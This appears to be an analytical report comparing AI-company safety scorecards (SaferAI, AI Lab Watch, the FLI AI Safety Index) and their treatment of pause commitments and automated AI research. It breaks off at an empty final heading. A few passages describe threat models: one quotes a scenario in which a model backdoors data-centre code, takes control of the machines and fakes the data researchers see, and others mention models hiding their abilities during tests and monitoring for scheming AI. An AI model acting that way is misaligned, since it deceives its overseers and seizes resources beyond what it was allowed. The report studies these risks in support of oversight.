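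The researchers single out OpenAI for setting numerical thresholds for self-improvement. OpenAI still scores only 25% on the criterion for quantitative thresholds, which requires a number for every risk. That is the highest score among the twelve companies, eight of which score 10% or less.

Google DeepMind says it will consider information from sources other than tests of a particular model, including "our own progress at accelerating ML R&D" (machine learning research). SaferAI gives it 50% for this, the best score on a criterion about monitoring changes in the outside world, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Google's own research doesn't fit that criterion well, but tracking it is valuable because a model might conceal its abilities in a test, while it would be harder to hide that the company's projects were finishing much sooner than they used to.

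However, Google has made the measurement less useful by removing its numerical example. Version 2.0 of its framework described a model that could substantially accelerate progress from the rates of 2020 to 2024, for example by doubling them. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", so two people with the same records could now disagree about whether Google had crossed the threshold. The old example was also much stricter than OpenAI's figure, which requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, though the two companies chose different baselines.

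The safeguards for this risk are the weakest part of most frameworks. SaferAI defines "assurance processes" as ways of showing that a model capable of causing harm will not do so, such as examining its inner workings for signs of deception. The median score for these processes is 6%. OpenAI leads with 30%, followed by Google DeepMind with 22% and Anthropic with 14%, while xAI, Naver and Cohere score 0%.

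This also affects the promise to halt, because eight of the twelve companies score 0% for defining how strong safeguards must be against dangers from the AI's own actions. If one of these companies stopped, it would have to decide during the pause what counts as safe enough to resume, while its staff and investors waited.

OpenAI gets 50% here because it lists five properties that could provide the assurance. One is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. An automated researcher would be designed to work autonomously, so OpenAI would have to rely on the other four.

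### What a perfect pause commitment would add

The appendix gives the weight of every criterion, which makes it possible to calculate how much a pause commitment is worth. Risk analysis and evaluation is 25% of the total. Within it, the section that turns accepted levels of risk into thresholds and requirements has a weight of 65%, and the policy on halting is 20% of that section. Multiplying the three gives the share of the overall score:

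0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.0325, or 3.25 percentage points.

A company with no policy on halting could therefore gain at most 3.25 points by writing a perfect one. Cohere would rise from 8% to about 11%. Google DeepMind, which already has 10% on the criterion, would gain 2.9 points and reach 23%, ahead of Meta but behind G42. OpenAI would gain 1.6 points, just enough to overtake Anthropic.

Removing a promise to halt development also has little effect on a company's overall score. If Anthropic's mark on this criterion fell from 50% to zero and nothing else changed, its overall score would drop from 34% to just under 33%, and it would lose first place to OpenAI by less than a percentage point. A company with zero on this criterion and full marks on everything else would score nearly 97%.

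Only four of SaferAI's 65 criteria carry more weight than the one for a policy of halting development, and the average criterion is worth about 1.5 points. One of those four, worth 5 points, is whether a company justifies leaving certain risks out of its framework. In principle, a company could gain more by explaining convincingly why it leaves out automated research than by promising to halt development because of it.

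A pause that outsiders could check would also earn marks on other criteria. On a generous count, the trigger would help with the two criteria on thresholds (2.2 points each), the named authority with the one on how decisions are made (1.6), and the outside check with the one on external audit (2.5). Together with the policy on halting, these criteria are worth nearly 12 points, and full marks on all five would raise OpenAI from 33% to about 39%. To get full marks, OpenAI would need clear thresholds and proper audits for every risk in its framework, not just for self-improvement.

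Spreading the marks makes some sense, because a promise to halt is useless without a test that would reveal when to do it, and SaferAI gives credit for the tests separately. But averaging the scores lets a company make up for a missing promise to stop with a good whistleblowing policy and detailed descriptions of its encryption, neither of which would replace that promise in an emergency. Criterion 2.2.4 and the reasons for its score are therefore a much better guide than the total to whether a company is prepared to pause.

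### Grading documents at face value

SaferAI's criterion on halting development rates only what a company's framework says. Stelling and colleagues say they take frameworks at face value, and they give xAI, one of the four companies with the highest mark on that criterion, as a case where doing so goes wrong. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on them. The draft of its framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

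A rating can also be too low, since a company with careful internal practices may publish very little about them. SaferAI answers that its criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly. This is convincing for a pause commitment, because a private intention to stop gives competitors no reason to do the same, and outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise they have never seen.

SaferAI also checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. It notes that a company could score well for defining a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model in time. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, a fivefold acceleration, gets credit for being numerical. SaferAI does not grade whether that is a sensible place to stop, or whether a twofold acceleration might already be too fast for the safeguards.

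SaferAI has a more direct interest in one of the results. It helped write the framework of G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, as the paper discloses. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and has the highest marks of any company for a management committee on risk and for external audits, both 90%. A framework written with the graders' help will tend to cover what they look for, so G42's rank deserves some caution. Even so, G42's mark for halting development is not high, at 25%.

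G42's result also fits a wider pattern. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The leading developers may have something to learn from the others. The researchers also suggest that companies behind the frontier can make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to act on what they publish. A company gives up little by promising to stop when AI can do its research if its models are years away from being able to.

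## AI Lab Watch and other trackers of what companies do

AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's one-person scorecard, was an attempt to grade how well companies were preparing for AI's dangers, which a company can do poorly even if it has published a good framework. He listed actions that he thought would make an AI catastrophe less likely, then searched public information for signs that each company was taking them.

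### The scorecard of July 2025

These are the scores AI Lab Watch gave on 13 July 2025, about two months before the updates ended:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
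| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

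Stein-Perlman weighted each category by how much it currently mattered for safety and how much the evidence revealed about it. He called the weights and scores largely judgment calls.

Anthropic's lead comes from two categories, risk assessment and safety research, which account for about 21 of its 27 points. Companies earn points in both for work on today's models, such as testing for dangerous abilities and publishing research that other companies can use.

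### Preparing for automated research

Scheming risk prevention, extreme security and planning are the categories most relevant to the point when AI takes over much of the research. They carry 39% of the weight but contribute less than 2 points to Anthropic's total and less than half a point to OpenAI's. If only these categories counted, with the same relative weights, Google DeepMind would come first with about 10% and Anthropic second with about 5%. OpenAI would get 1%, the same as Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

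The planning category covers whether a company has planned for dangerous abilities appearing soon and for safety turning out to be hard. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* says a good plan should cover what the company will do, beyond making its AI safe, once that AI can make top human scientists obsolete. Stein-Perlman rejects the plan of solving AI safety completely and then handing control to a democratic process, because the solution would probably take years and somebody else would build superintelligence in the meantime.

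In the best plan he had heard, which he credits largely to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a company builds AI that is as capable as top scientists and trustworthy enough for people to defer to its advice. He allows five to ten years for this. To get that time, the company would persuade the US government to impose a long pause, during which no one could build far more powerful systems.

OpenAI's zero for planning is old. The company has since published its proposals for safety cases during training, which might earn it something today.

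A model schemes if it pretends to be well behaved while undermining safety measures to gain power. No company scored above 8% for preparing for this. An automated researcher would be an especially dangerous schemer because it needs access to the company's computing power and perhaps its model weights. *What AI companies should do* quotes a scenario in which a model working on a data centre's code adds a backdoor and takes control of the machines. The model then spends a month growing more capable while the human researchers look at data it has faked.

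Stein-Perlman wants companies to assume that a model is scheming and test whether their monitoring would catch it. He says a company that catches a scheming model should tell everyone and pause deployment, or at least switch off the riskier uses and examine suspicious outputs more closely. His recommendation specifies both a trigger and a required action, but according to his scorecard, no company had adopted it as a rule.

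### Why security affects a pause

The security category covers whether a company will be able to protect its weights and code from the most capable state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. If a rival can immediately steal a model that capable, the developer loses the lead that would have let it slow down safely. Good security is therefore nearly essential for a pause by one company to be useful.

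The think tank RAND ranks security for model weights from SL1 to SL5. SL5 is the level needed against top-priority attacks by the strongest states. According to AI Lab Watch, the leading companies' published policies aimed for only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. Stein-Perlman judged OpenAI's "High" standard to be around SL2 or slightly better, but so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether the company met it. Anthropic promised eventual protection against state-level thieves without explaining how it would achieve this.

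He wanted SL5 for AI that makes a company's employees ten times as fast. He estimated that such AI would only triple the pace of overall progress, which is below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's lagging indicator. OpenAI would therefore not have to apply its strictest security unless it judged the model to be a superhuman research scientist.

Stein-Perlman estimated that a company would need at least a couple of years to reach SL5, partly because the work may include rebuilding data centres. He thought that AI able to accelerate research massively might arrive as early as 2027. He asked companies to become able to switch to extreme security within about three months, at a tolerable burden, rather than to operate at SL5 straight away. His example of a tolerable burden was $10 billion to set up, another $10 billion a year, and a 75% slowdown in research.

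That slowdown would be large even for a company with automated researchers. If AI had tripled the company's pace, a 75% cut would leave it at three quarters of its original speed. This helps explain why no company planned to do this alone, and Stein-Perlman concluded that strong security needs coordination. In the meantime, he wanted companies to state what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fell short of it.

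Coordination is difficult because a company cannot readily prove to others how secure it is. This also weakens the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its safeguards, judge that doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but to meet them for security, OpenAI would have to know how well the rival is protected.

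### No category for pausing

None of the seven categories is about readiness to pause. The 2024 scorecard had no such category either, though a company's plan for a pause may have earned marks within one of its categories, which included deployment, training, security and internal governance. *What AI companies should do* has a footnote listing less important or more speculative actions, where Stein-Perlman suggests that companies make a pause less costly in case they need one, and plan what their staff would do during it.

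The low priority fits Stein-Perlman's other views. He has written that a responsible developer should not pause unilaterally, but should talk openly about the risks and what it would do in different circumstances. He kept a list of companies' commitments, but AI Lab Watch did not connect it to the scorecard.

His reasoning is clearest on security. He agrees that it would be enough for a company to promise not to create a very dangerous model until it could protect the weights, if it kept its word, but he would rather it started work on security early. A company that starts too late will either go ahead unsafely or stop while less scrupulous developers race on.

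This is a good argument for grading preparation but a weaker one for leaving out the pause, because by his own scores every company was badly behind on security. A company in that position needs a rule for what to do if the model is ready before its security is. A company ready to stop and one determined to carry on could both score 3% for security, so that category would not show the difference.

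### AISafetyClaims.org and the companies' own tests

A company that has promised to stop at a capability threshold still has to notice when a model reaches it. In 2025 Stein-Perlman started a second website, AISafetyClaims.org, to examine whether companies' tests supported their claims about their models' abilities. Stein-Perlman (2025), *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, concluded that they mostly did not. Companies published results, in which the models often did well, without explaining why those results meant a model was safe or what result would have changed their minds. He also thought the companies' tests drew out less of their models' abilities than a determined user could.

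His main example on AI research concerns RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, on which a score of 100% very roughly matches a human expert. Anthropic tested two models on some of the tasks. Claude 3.6, as the older model is known, scored 21%, and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 3 points higher, at 24%. But *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* reported that METR had already got 51% out of the older model on the same tasks, 30 points more than Anthropic did.

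Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because their infrastructure differed. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he had not investigated it, so poor testing may not explain the whole gap. His complaint that Anthropic should have discussed METR's figure still holds, because anyone who read only Anthropic's report would have thought the model was about half as capable as METR had found its predecessor to be.

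The number of attempts a model gets also affects its score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, allowing the model one try. It later recalculated the score with several tries and got about 0.72. Extra tries can raise a score this much because a model with a 15% chance of succeeding at a task has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries.

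The right figure depends on the work. The higher one better reflects the model's real usefulness if a researcher can run eight versions of a program and immediately see which is fastest, but the lower one is fairer if an expert needs a day to judge each attempt. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because developers could probably improve such a model easily. By 2025 it allowed one try on its AI research tasks.

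Tests can also make a model look too capable. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that the tests of the time required little long-term memory or learning on the job, both of which a real researcher needs. The models in these examples are now long out of date, but the problem remains for thresholds that companies have yet to reach. An error of this size could delay a promised halt by a generation of models.

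Stein-Perlman was unsure how much any of this mattered. He told a reader in a written reply that he did not expect test results to affect companies' training and deployment decisions much in practice.

### Checking whether companies kept earlier promises

Other trackers take a company's promises as given and check whether the company keeps them. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments shortly after 10 February 2025, the deadline for publishing their frameworks. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The group found risk thresholds vague across all the companies.

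The Midas Project, which relies on donations and is staffed mostly by volunteers, assessed progress on five components of the commitment. When it announced the grades, it gave no separate result for the promise to stop in extreme cases. It would have had little to report, because a company can break that promise only once an extreme case arises, whereas anyone can check on the day of a deadline whether a company has published a framework.

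*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined an older set of promises, the eight commitments that 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as testing models, protecting weights and reporting limitations. It divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words and none concerning pausing, and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%.

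The weakest area was again the security of model weights, where the average score was 17%. It had three indicators, so the sixteen companies earned about 8 of the 48 available marks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of these, and the other eleven companies earned none. The marks are for disclosure, however, so a company that kept its excellent security measures secret would get zero, and secrecy is easier to defend here than for most promises.

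Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies report on what they have done, for instance after six months. Under a pledge to pause, a company would report on its preparations, such as who can order a stop and whether it has rehearsed one. Outsiders could then check part of the pledge before any emergency.

UC Berkeley also assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against recommended risk-management practices in April 2026 and found that the companies followed them to varying degrees, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

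OpenAI's scores depended heavily on the standard used. It got 83% for its White House commitments, 33% from SaferAI and 17% from AI Lab Watch. When Stein-Perlman announced his new scorecard, a reader asked what 100% would mean, a question that applies to all of these scores. For the White House study, it means that a company has published evidence of doing everything it promised in 2023, so this is the only one of the three scores that is easier to raise when the promises are modest. For SaferAI, it means having a framework as thorough as those of much older industries. For AI Lab Watch, it means doing what Stein-Perlman thinks a responsible developer should do.

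### What one person can and cannot do

AI Lab Watch ended when its author stopped working on it. Its scores therefore predate Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026 and OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement. His newsletter stopped too, and Reletter's directory entry, *AI Lab Watch*, dates the latest issue to September 2025. An organisation can also lose interest or money, but it can replace staff who leave.

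Relying on one grader also makes it hard to tell how much a score reflects that person's own views. Stein-Perlman gave scheming almost twice the weight of misuse, and someone more worried about biological weapons would have given misuse more weight. No second person scored the same evidence independently, so nobody knows whether another grader would have given Google DeepMind 26% for planning or a very different score. He was open about this and told readers that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

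A single author has an advantage in written commentary. Stein-Perlman called all existing responsible scaling policies "super weak" and told readers not to expect them to matter. A panel would struggle to agree on a statement like that, and a group that depends on companies for access might hesitate to publish it. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half of a panel gives a company's pause plan 0% and the other half gives it 60%, the published score is 30%, which no panelist gave. Stein-Perlman's readers know whose opinion they are getting and can allow for his doubts about unilateral pauses.

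Stein-Perlman also made testable predictions. In his 2025 post on security, he wrote that companies would probably not follow their current safety policies, and that the policies allowed them to abandon burdensome plans. Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is some evidence for the second point but not for the first, because Anthropic rewrote the commitment before it had to act on it.

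## How the AI Safety Index works, and its 2024 and 2025 editions

The AI Safety Index has many people do the work that Stein-Perlman did alone. The Future of Life Institute published three editions between December 2024 and December 2025. The leading companies' overall grades improved over that year, but no company scored above a D for existential safety in either 2025 edition. Only the first edition had a separate indicator for pausing.

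### From evidence to a grade

The staff first choose the companies and the indicators, which are specific points of comparison, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. They sort the indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. For each domain, they compile the evidence, including the companies' survey answers, in a grading sheet.

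For the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute sent the sheets to eight reviewers on 10 November and closed the grading ten days later. Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain rather than a mark for every indicator. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can treat a promise to pause as decisive while another ignores it. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well, and each domain needs at least three reviewers. The institute publishes the averages and some reviewer comments but keeps individual grades confidential.

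The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 1.0 for a D, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. Each domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. In winter 2025, Anthropic's domain scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which gave it an overall score of 2.67.

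The institute then turns the score back into a letter by rounding down. Anthropic's 2.67 fell just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, so it got a C+. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. If every reviewer had given Anthropic an F for existential safety, its overall score would have been 2.47, still a C+.

Reviewers are supposed to grade against a fixed standard, not against the other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave them these descriptions for the two domains closest to the question of pausing:

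| Grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rigorously guarantees acceptable risk, with reliable outside enforcement | Strong quantitative guarantees against catastrophe from superintelligent AI |
| B | Protects society with high confidence, with robust outside oversight | Strategy will very likely prevent catastrophe |
| C | Will probably protect society, with some outside oversight | Strategy will probably prevent catastrophe |
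| D | Might protect society, or the company is still writing it | Strategy might reduce some large risks |
| F | No plan for a framework, or one that cannot prevent unacceptable risk | No strategy, or a useless one |

A C for existential safety is a fairly strong endorsement on this scale, because it means the reviewer thinks the company's strategy will probably work.

### The grades in three editions

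The number of companies rose from six to seven and then eight. The first edition had 42 indicators and the winter 2025 edition had 35. The winter report counts 34 in the summer edition, although that edition's web page lists only 30. These are the overall grades, with the July 2025 figures from the Future of Life Institute's summer scorecard:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
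|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.98) |

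OpenAI passed Google DeepMind in the July 2025 edition, and the institute's press release, Hardin's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (2025), led with the change. The two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), reported modest progress by some companies but a "striking lack of commitment to many areas of safety", especially to preventing a loss of control over AI.

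DeepSeek's score almost tripled between July and December 2025, though the company still had no safety framework. For the winter edition, the institute began giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies tend to follow government standards instead of publishing their own commitments. Some of the rise may therefore reflect what reviewers learned about Chinese regulation rather than changes at DeepSeek.

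The grades for safety frameworks and existential safety moved very differently:

| Company | Frameworks, December 2024 | Frameworks, December 2025 | Existential safety, December 2024 | Existential safety, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ (1.67) | C+ (2.65) | D+ (1.57) | D (1.22) |
| OpenAI | D- (0.90) | C+ (2.55) | D- (0.93) | D (1.00) |
| Google DeepMind | D- (0.80) | C+ (2.45) | D (1.10) | D (1.15) |
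| xAI | F (0.35) | D+ (1.50) | F (0.35) | F (0.40) |
| Meta | F (0.35) | D+ (1.62) | F (0.17) | F (0.33) |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | F (0.35) | D- (0.88) | F (0.00) | F (0.33) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.55) | Not graded | F (0.00) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | F (0.55) | Not graded | F (0.00) |

Meta and xAI improved on frameworks because neither had published one in 2024. The gains among the top three are harder to interpret. OpenAI gained 1.65 points after adopting its April 2025 framework, even though that framework makes an exception for rivals' models. Anthropic and Google also gained, although SaferAI had found some of their promises weaker. The institute had also changed its indicators and part of its panel. A better framework grade is therefore poor evidence that a company has made a firmer promise to halt.

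On existential safety, Anthropic's score fell and the other two leaders' scores barely changed. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, but the lowest averages partly reveal them. The lowest grade above an F is worth 0.7, so an average of 0.33 means that more than half the reviewers gave an F. DeepSeek and Alibaba got an F from every reviewer.

### What the institute asked about halting

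The 2024 index had eight indicators for safety frameworks, including "Conditional pauses". Future of Life Institute staff told the reviewers what three companies had promised to do if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic's provisions resembled those in the later version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Under OpenAI's framework at the time, the company could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. The framework had no separate category for self-improvement.

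Google wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The second option gave Google a way to avoid pausing. Even so, Google mentioned a halt explicitly, whereas the version METR quoted a year later only implied one.

The same sheets contained two numerical thresholds for faster AI research. Anthropic's applied if the effective computing power behind the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it would have in two at the average pace of 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that pace at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth would be 1,225-fold (35 × 35), which it rounded to 1,000. Google's lower threshold gave the example of a model that could make algorithms improve three times as fast. In the later version 2.0, the figure was twice as fast.

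The reviewers concluded that no company had defined its conditional pauses specifically enough. One reviewer suggested that outside events and expert opinion should help trigger a pause. That would make sense for automated research, since a company's own tests may miss the change.

The institute's survey also asked whether a company had published a test-based threshold at which it would withhold a model and pause development. A second question asked whether the company was prepared to pause if the risk of a global catastrophe became too high, and what probability of catastrophe it would accept before doing so. An answer to the second question would have given outsiders a number to hold the company to. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not fill in the survey. Of the two that did, xAI and Zhipu AI, one answered "NO" to the question about a published threshold and the other left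 it blank.

The reviewers' evidence also included other statements about stopping. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that if AI safety turned out to be unsolvable, its role would be to show this and push for a halt to AI progress. OpenAI wrote that year that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". Its charter also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and help it instead, in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. These statements go further than many frameworks, but they give no measurable trigger, so nobody could use them to show that a company should have stopped.

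By July 2025, the index no longer had a separate indicator on pausing. The winter edition's list has none, and the Future of Life Institute dropped only two of the summer indicators, both on models' resistance to attack, so the summer edition had none either. The index now assesses safety frameworks with four indicators, which match SaferAI's four groups of criteria. The closest to the old indicator is "Risk Analysis & Evaluation", which covers whether a company has measurable thresholds "that trigger specific responses". This group includes SaferAI's criterion on halting development, along with much else.

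If a reviewer had weighted the eight 2024 indicators equally, pause promises would have counted for 12.5% of the framework grade. Under SaferAI's weights in 2025, they would have counted for 3.25%, about a quarter as much. Since frameworks are one of six domains, that 3.25% is roughly half a percent of the overall score. Reviewers did not have to use these weights, but the 2025 list had no separate indicator for pausing.

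Some reviewers were mostly concerned about who has the authority to halt development or deployment. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision at their company. Google names several internal bodies, but reviewers could not tell whether any of them could halt deployment without the executives' agreement. They also found that Meta had not defined how it would decide to halt development, whereas SaferAI credited Meta with the clearest process for doing so. Both judgments could be partly right, since a framework can specify when to stop without naming anyone who has the authority to order it.

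In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that four leading companies had weakened or abandoned their pause pledges.

### Reviewers on automated research

The reviewers commented most directly on automated research in the winter 2025 edition, under existential safety, where they thought some companies had set their thresholds too high. They cited Anthropic, which required a model to "automate the work of junior researchers" before certain safeguards applied. One reviewer called this unrealistic if "we are not good enough at eliciting and making effective use of AI capabilities".

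A model might be able to do a junior researcher's job with the right software around it, but its developer might need six months to build that software. Until then, the model would seem to be below the threshold, and the company's staff may have been using it for half a year by the time the company discovers what it can do. METR's higher score for an older Claude model, which Stein-Perlman contrasted with Anthropic's own result, suggests that gaps like this are possible.

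Anthropic could answer that an ability nobody knows how to use cannot speed up research. This defence is reasonable if the only danger is faster research, but weaker if a model might pursue its own aims, because the model could use abilities its developer had failed to find.

The existential safety domain also has an indicator for the controls a company uses to detect and prevent a model's misbehaviour during internal deployment. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI and Meta had made no commitments on such monitoring. Z.ai had disclosed a fairly concrete mechanism, but a reviewer considered it inadequate for "powerful scheming AI". Z.ai did stand out for having outsiders assess its models before using them widely inside the company.

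The reviewers saw a "foundational hypocrisy" in companies racing to build AGI without a credible plan for controlling it. The institute recommended that each company either present such a plan or make clear that it does not intend to build AGI.

### How the companies responded

The companies became more willing to answer the Future of Life Institute's questions. In 2024, OpenAI declined to provide any information for the institute's survey, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta emailed links to public documents. Only xAI and Zhipu AI answered the questions. Asked about internal audits, xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, wrote that he would "go to various random meetings to see what's happening". xAI said a question about whether companies tested models during training for early signs of catastrophic abilities did not apply because its models were not at the frontier. Zhipu AI replied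 to the same question with "Not convenient to disclose".

These two companies received the highest grades for transparency, a C each, ahead of Anthropic's D+. Taking part in the survey helped them, because companies that refused lost one grade step in transparency, or about 0.05 points overall. Reviewers also liked xAI's support for Senate Bill 1047, a proposed California safety law that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed.

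By the winter 2025 edition, the survey was down to 34 questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai answered it, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Taking part counts in a company's favour, so a company may answer without accepting its grades.

Some companies also did things the institute wanted. Meta and xAI published frameworks, Anthropic promised to release its whistleblowing policy, and Z.ai said it was working on a plan for existential risks. The index may have had little to do with the frameworks, since both companies had already promised them in Seoul. None of the improvements the institute listed was a firmer commitment to halt development. Z.ai came closest by saying it was willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency.

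### The institute's campaigns and its reviewers' independence

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation and against the unchecked development of superintelligence. In 2023, it published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the letter in discussing researchers' complaints that AI lacks the oversight other high-risk industries have. In October 2025, the institute issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, blamed the companies' poor grades on there being "fewer regulations on AI than on making sandwiches", The American Bazaar reported.

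The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) describes the index as an "impartial evaluation" that creates "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Tegmark said the first edition's purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to an article excerpted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Press coverage has supplied some of this pressure. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for earning some of the worst grades possible.

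The index's claim to impartiality rests on its panel of reviewers. Tegmark invited volunteer reviewers for the first edition. The Future of Life Institute looked for academics rather than people from the industry, to limit conflicts of interest. This protects well against favouritism towards a company, probably the most serious danger for a ranking of companies.

The reviewers are not necessarily neutral about AI policy. Sneha Revanur and David Krueger both served on the panel in 2024 and winter 2025. Revanur leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Krueger does research on reducing the risk of human extinction and is also a public advocate. When the first edition came out, he called it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders predict AI could end humanity had no strategy to prevent it. The institute acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds shape their judgments.

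The institute's own views affect the index mainly through its choice of questions and standards. In 2024, its description of an A for transparency began with actively advocating safety regulation, and its description of an F covered companies that tried to block such regulation. The winter 2025 edition added an indicator for whether a company had endorsed the institute's statement on superintelligence. A company that thinks the statement is wrong can therefore lose credit for saying so, even if it builds its models carefully.

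This has little effect on the top of the ranking. In winter 2025, the indicators on regulation and on the superintelligence statement both belonged to the information-sharing domain. Without that domain, Anthropic would still lead with 2.46, followed by OpenAI with 2.17 and Google DeepMind with 2.04. Meta, which had lobbied against several AI laws, would gain the most, moving from sixth place to fourth.

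## The 2026 AI Safety Index and the retreat from pause pledges

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. All four did weaken their wording, but some gave up much more than others. The change is hardly reflected in that edition's grades. Anthropic rewrote its pledge more openly than any other company, and its grade for safety frameworks went up.

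### The summer 2026 edition

The institute added the French developer Mistral to this edition, bringing the number of companies to nine. Seven reviewers graded them on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The two new indicators cover safety incidents and military use, so there is still no separate indicator for pausing. Five companies answered the survey, and xAI skipped it for the first time since the index began.

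No winter 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet. On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition on its home page. The institute released the previous winter edition on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), so the next one may be close.

The table sets the summer grades beside those from Future of Life Institute scorecards for winter 2025.

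| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ to B- | D to D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ to C+ | D to D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ to C | D to D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ to C- | F to F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- to D- | F to F |
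| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F to D- | F to F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ to D | F to F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F to F | F to F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

Existential safety remains the weakest domain. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better successors, and said this risked an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

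### How one reviewer's remark became the panel's verdict

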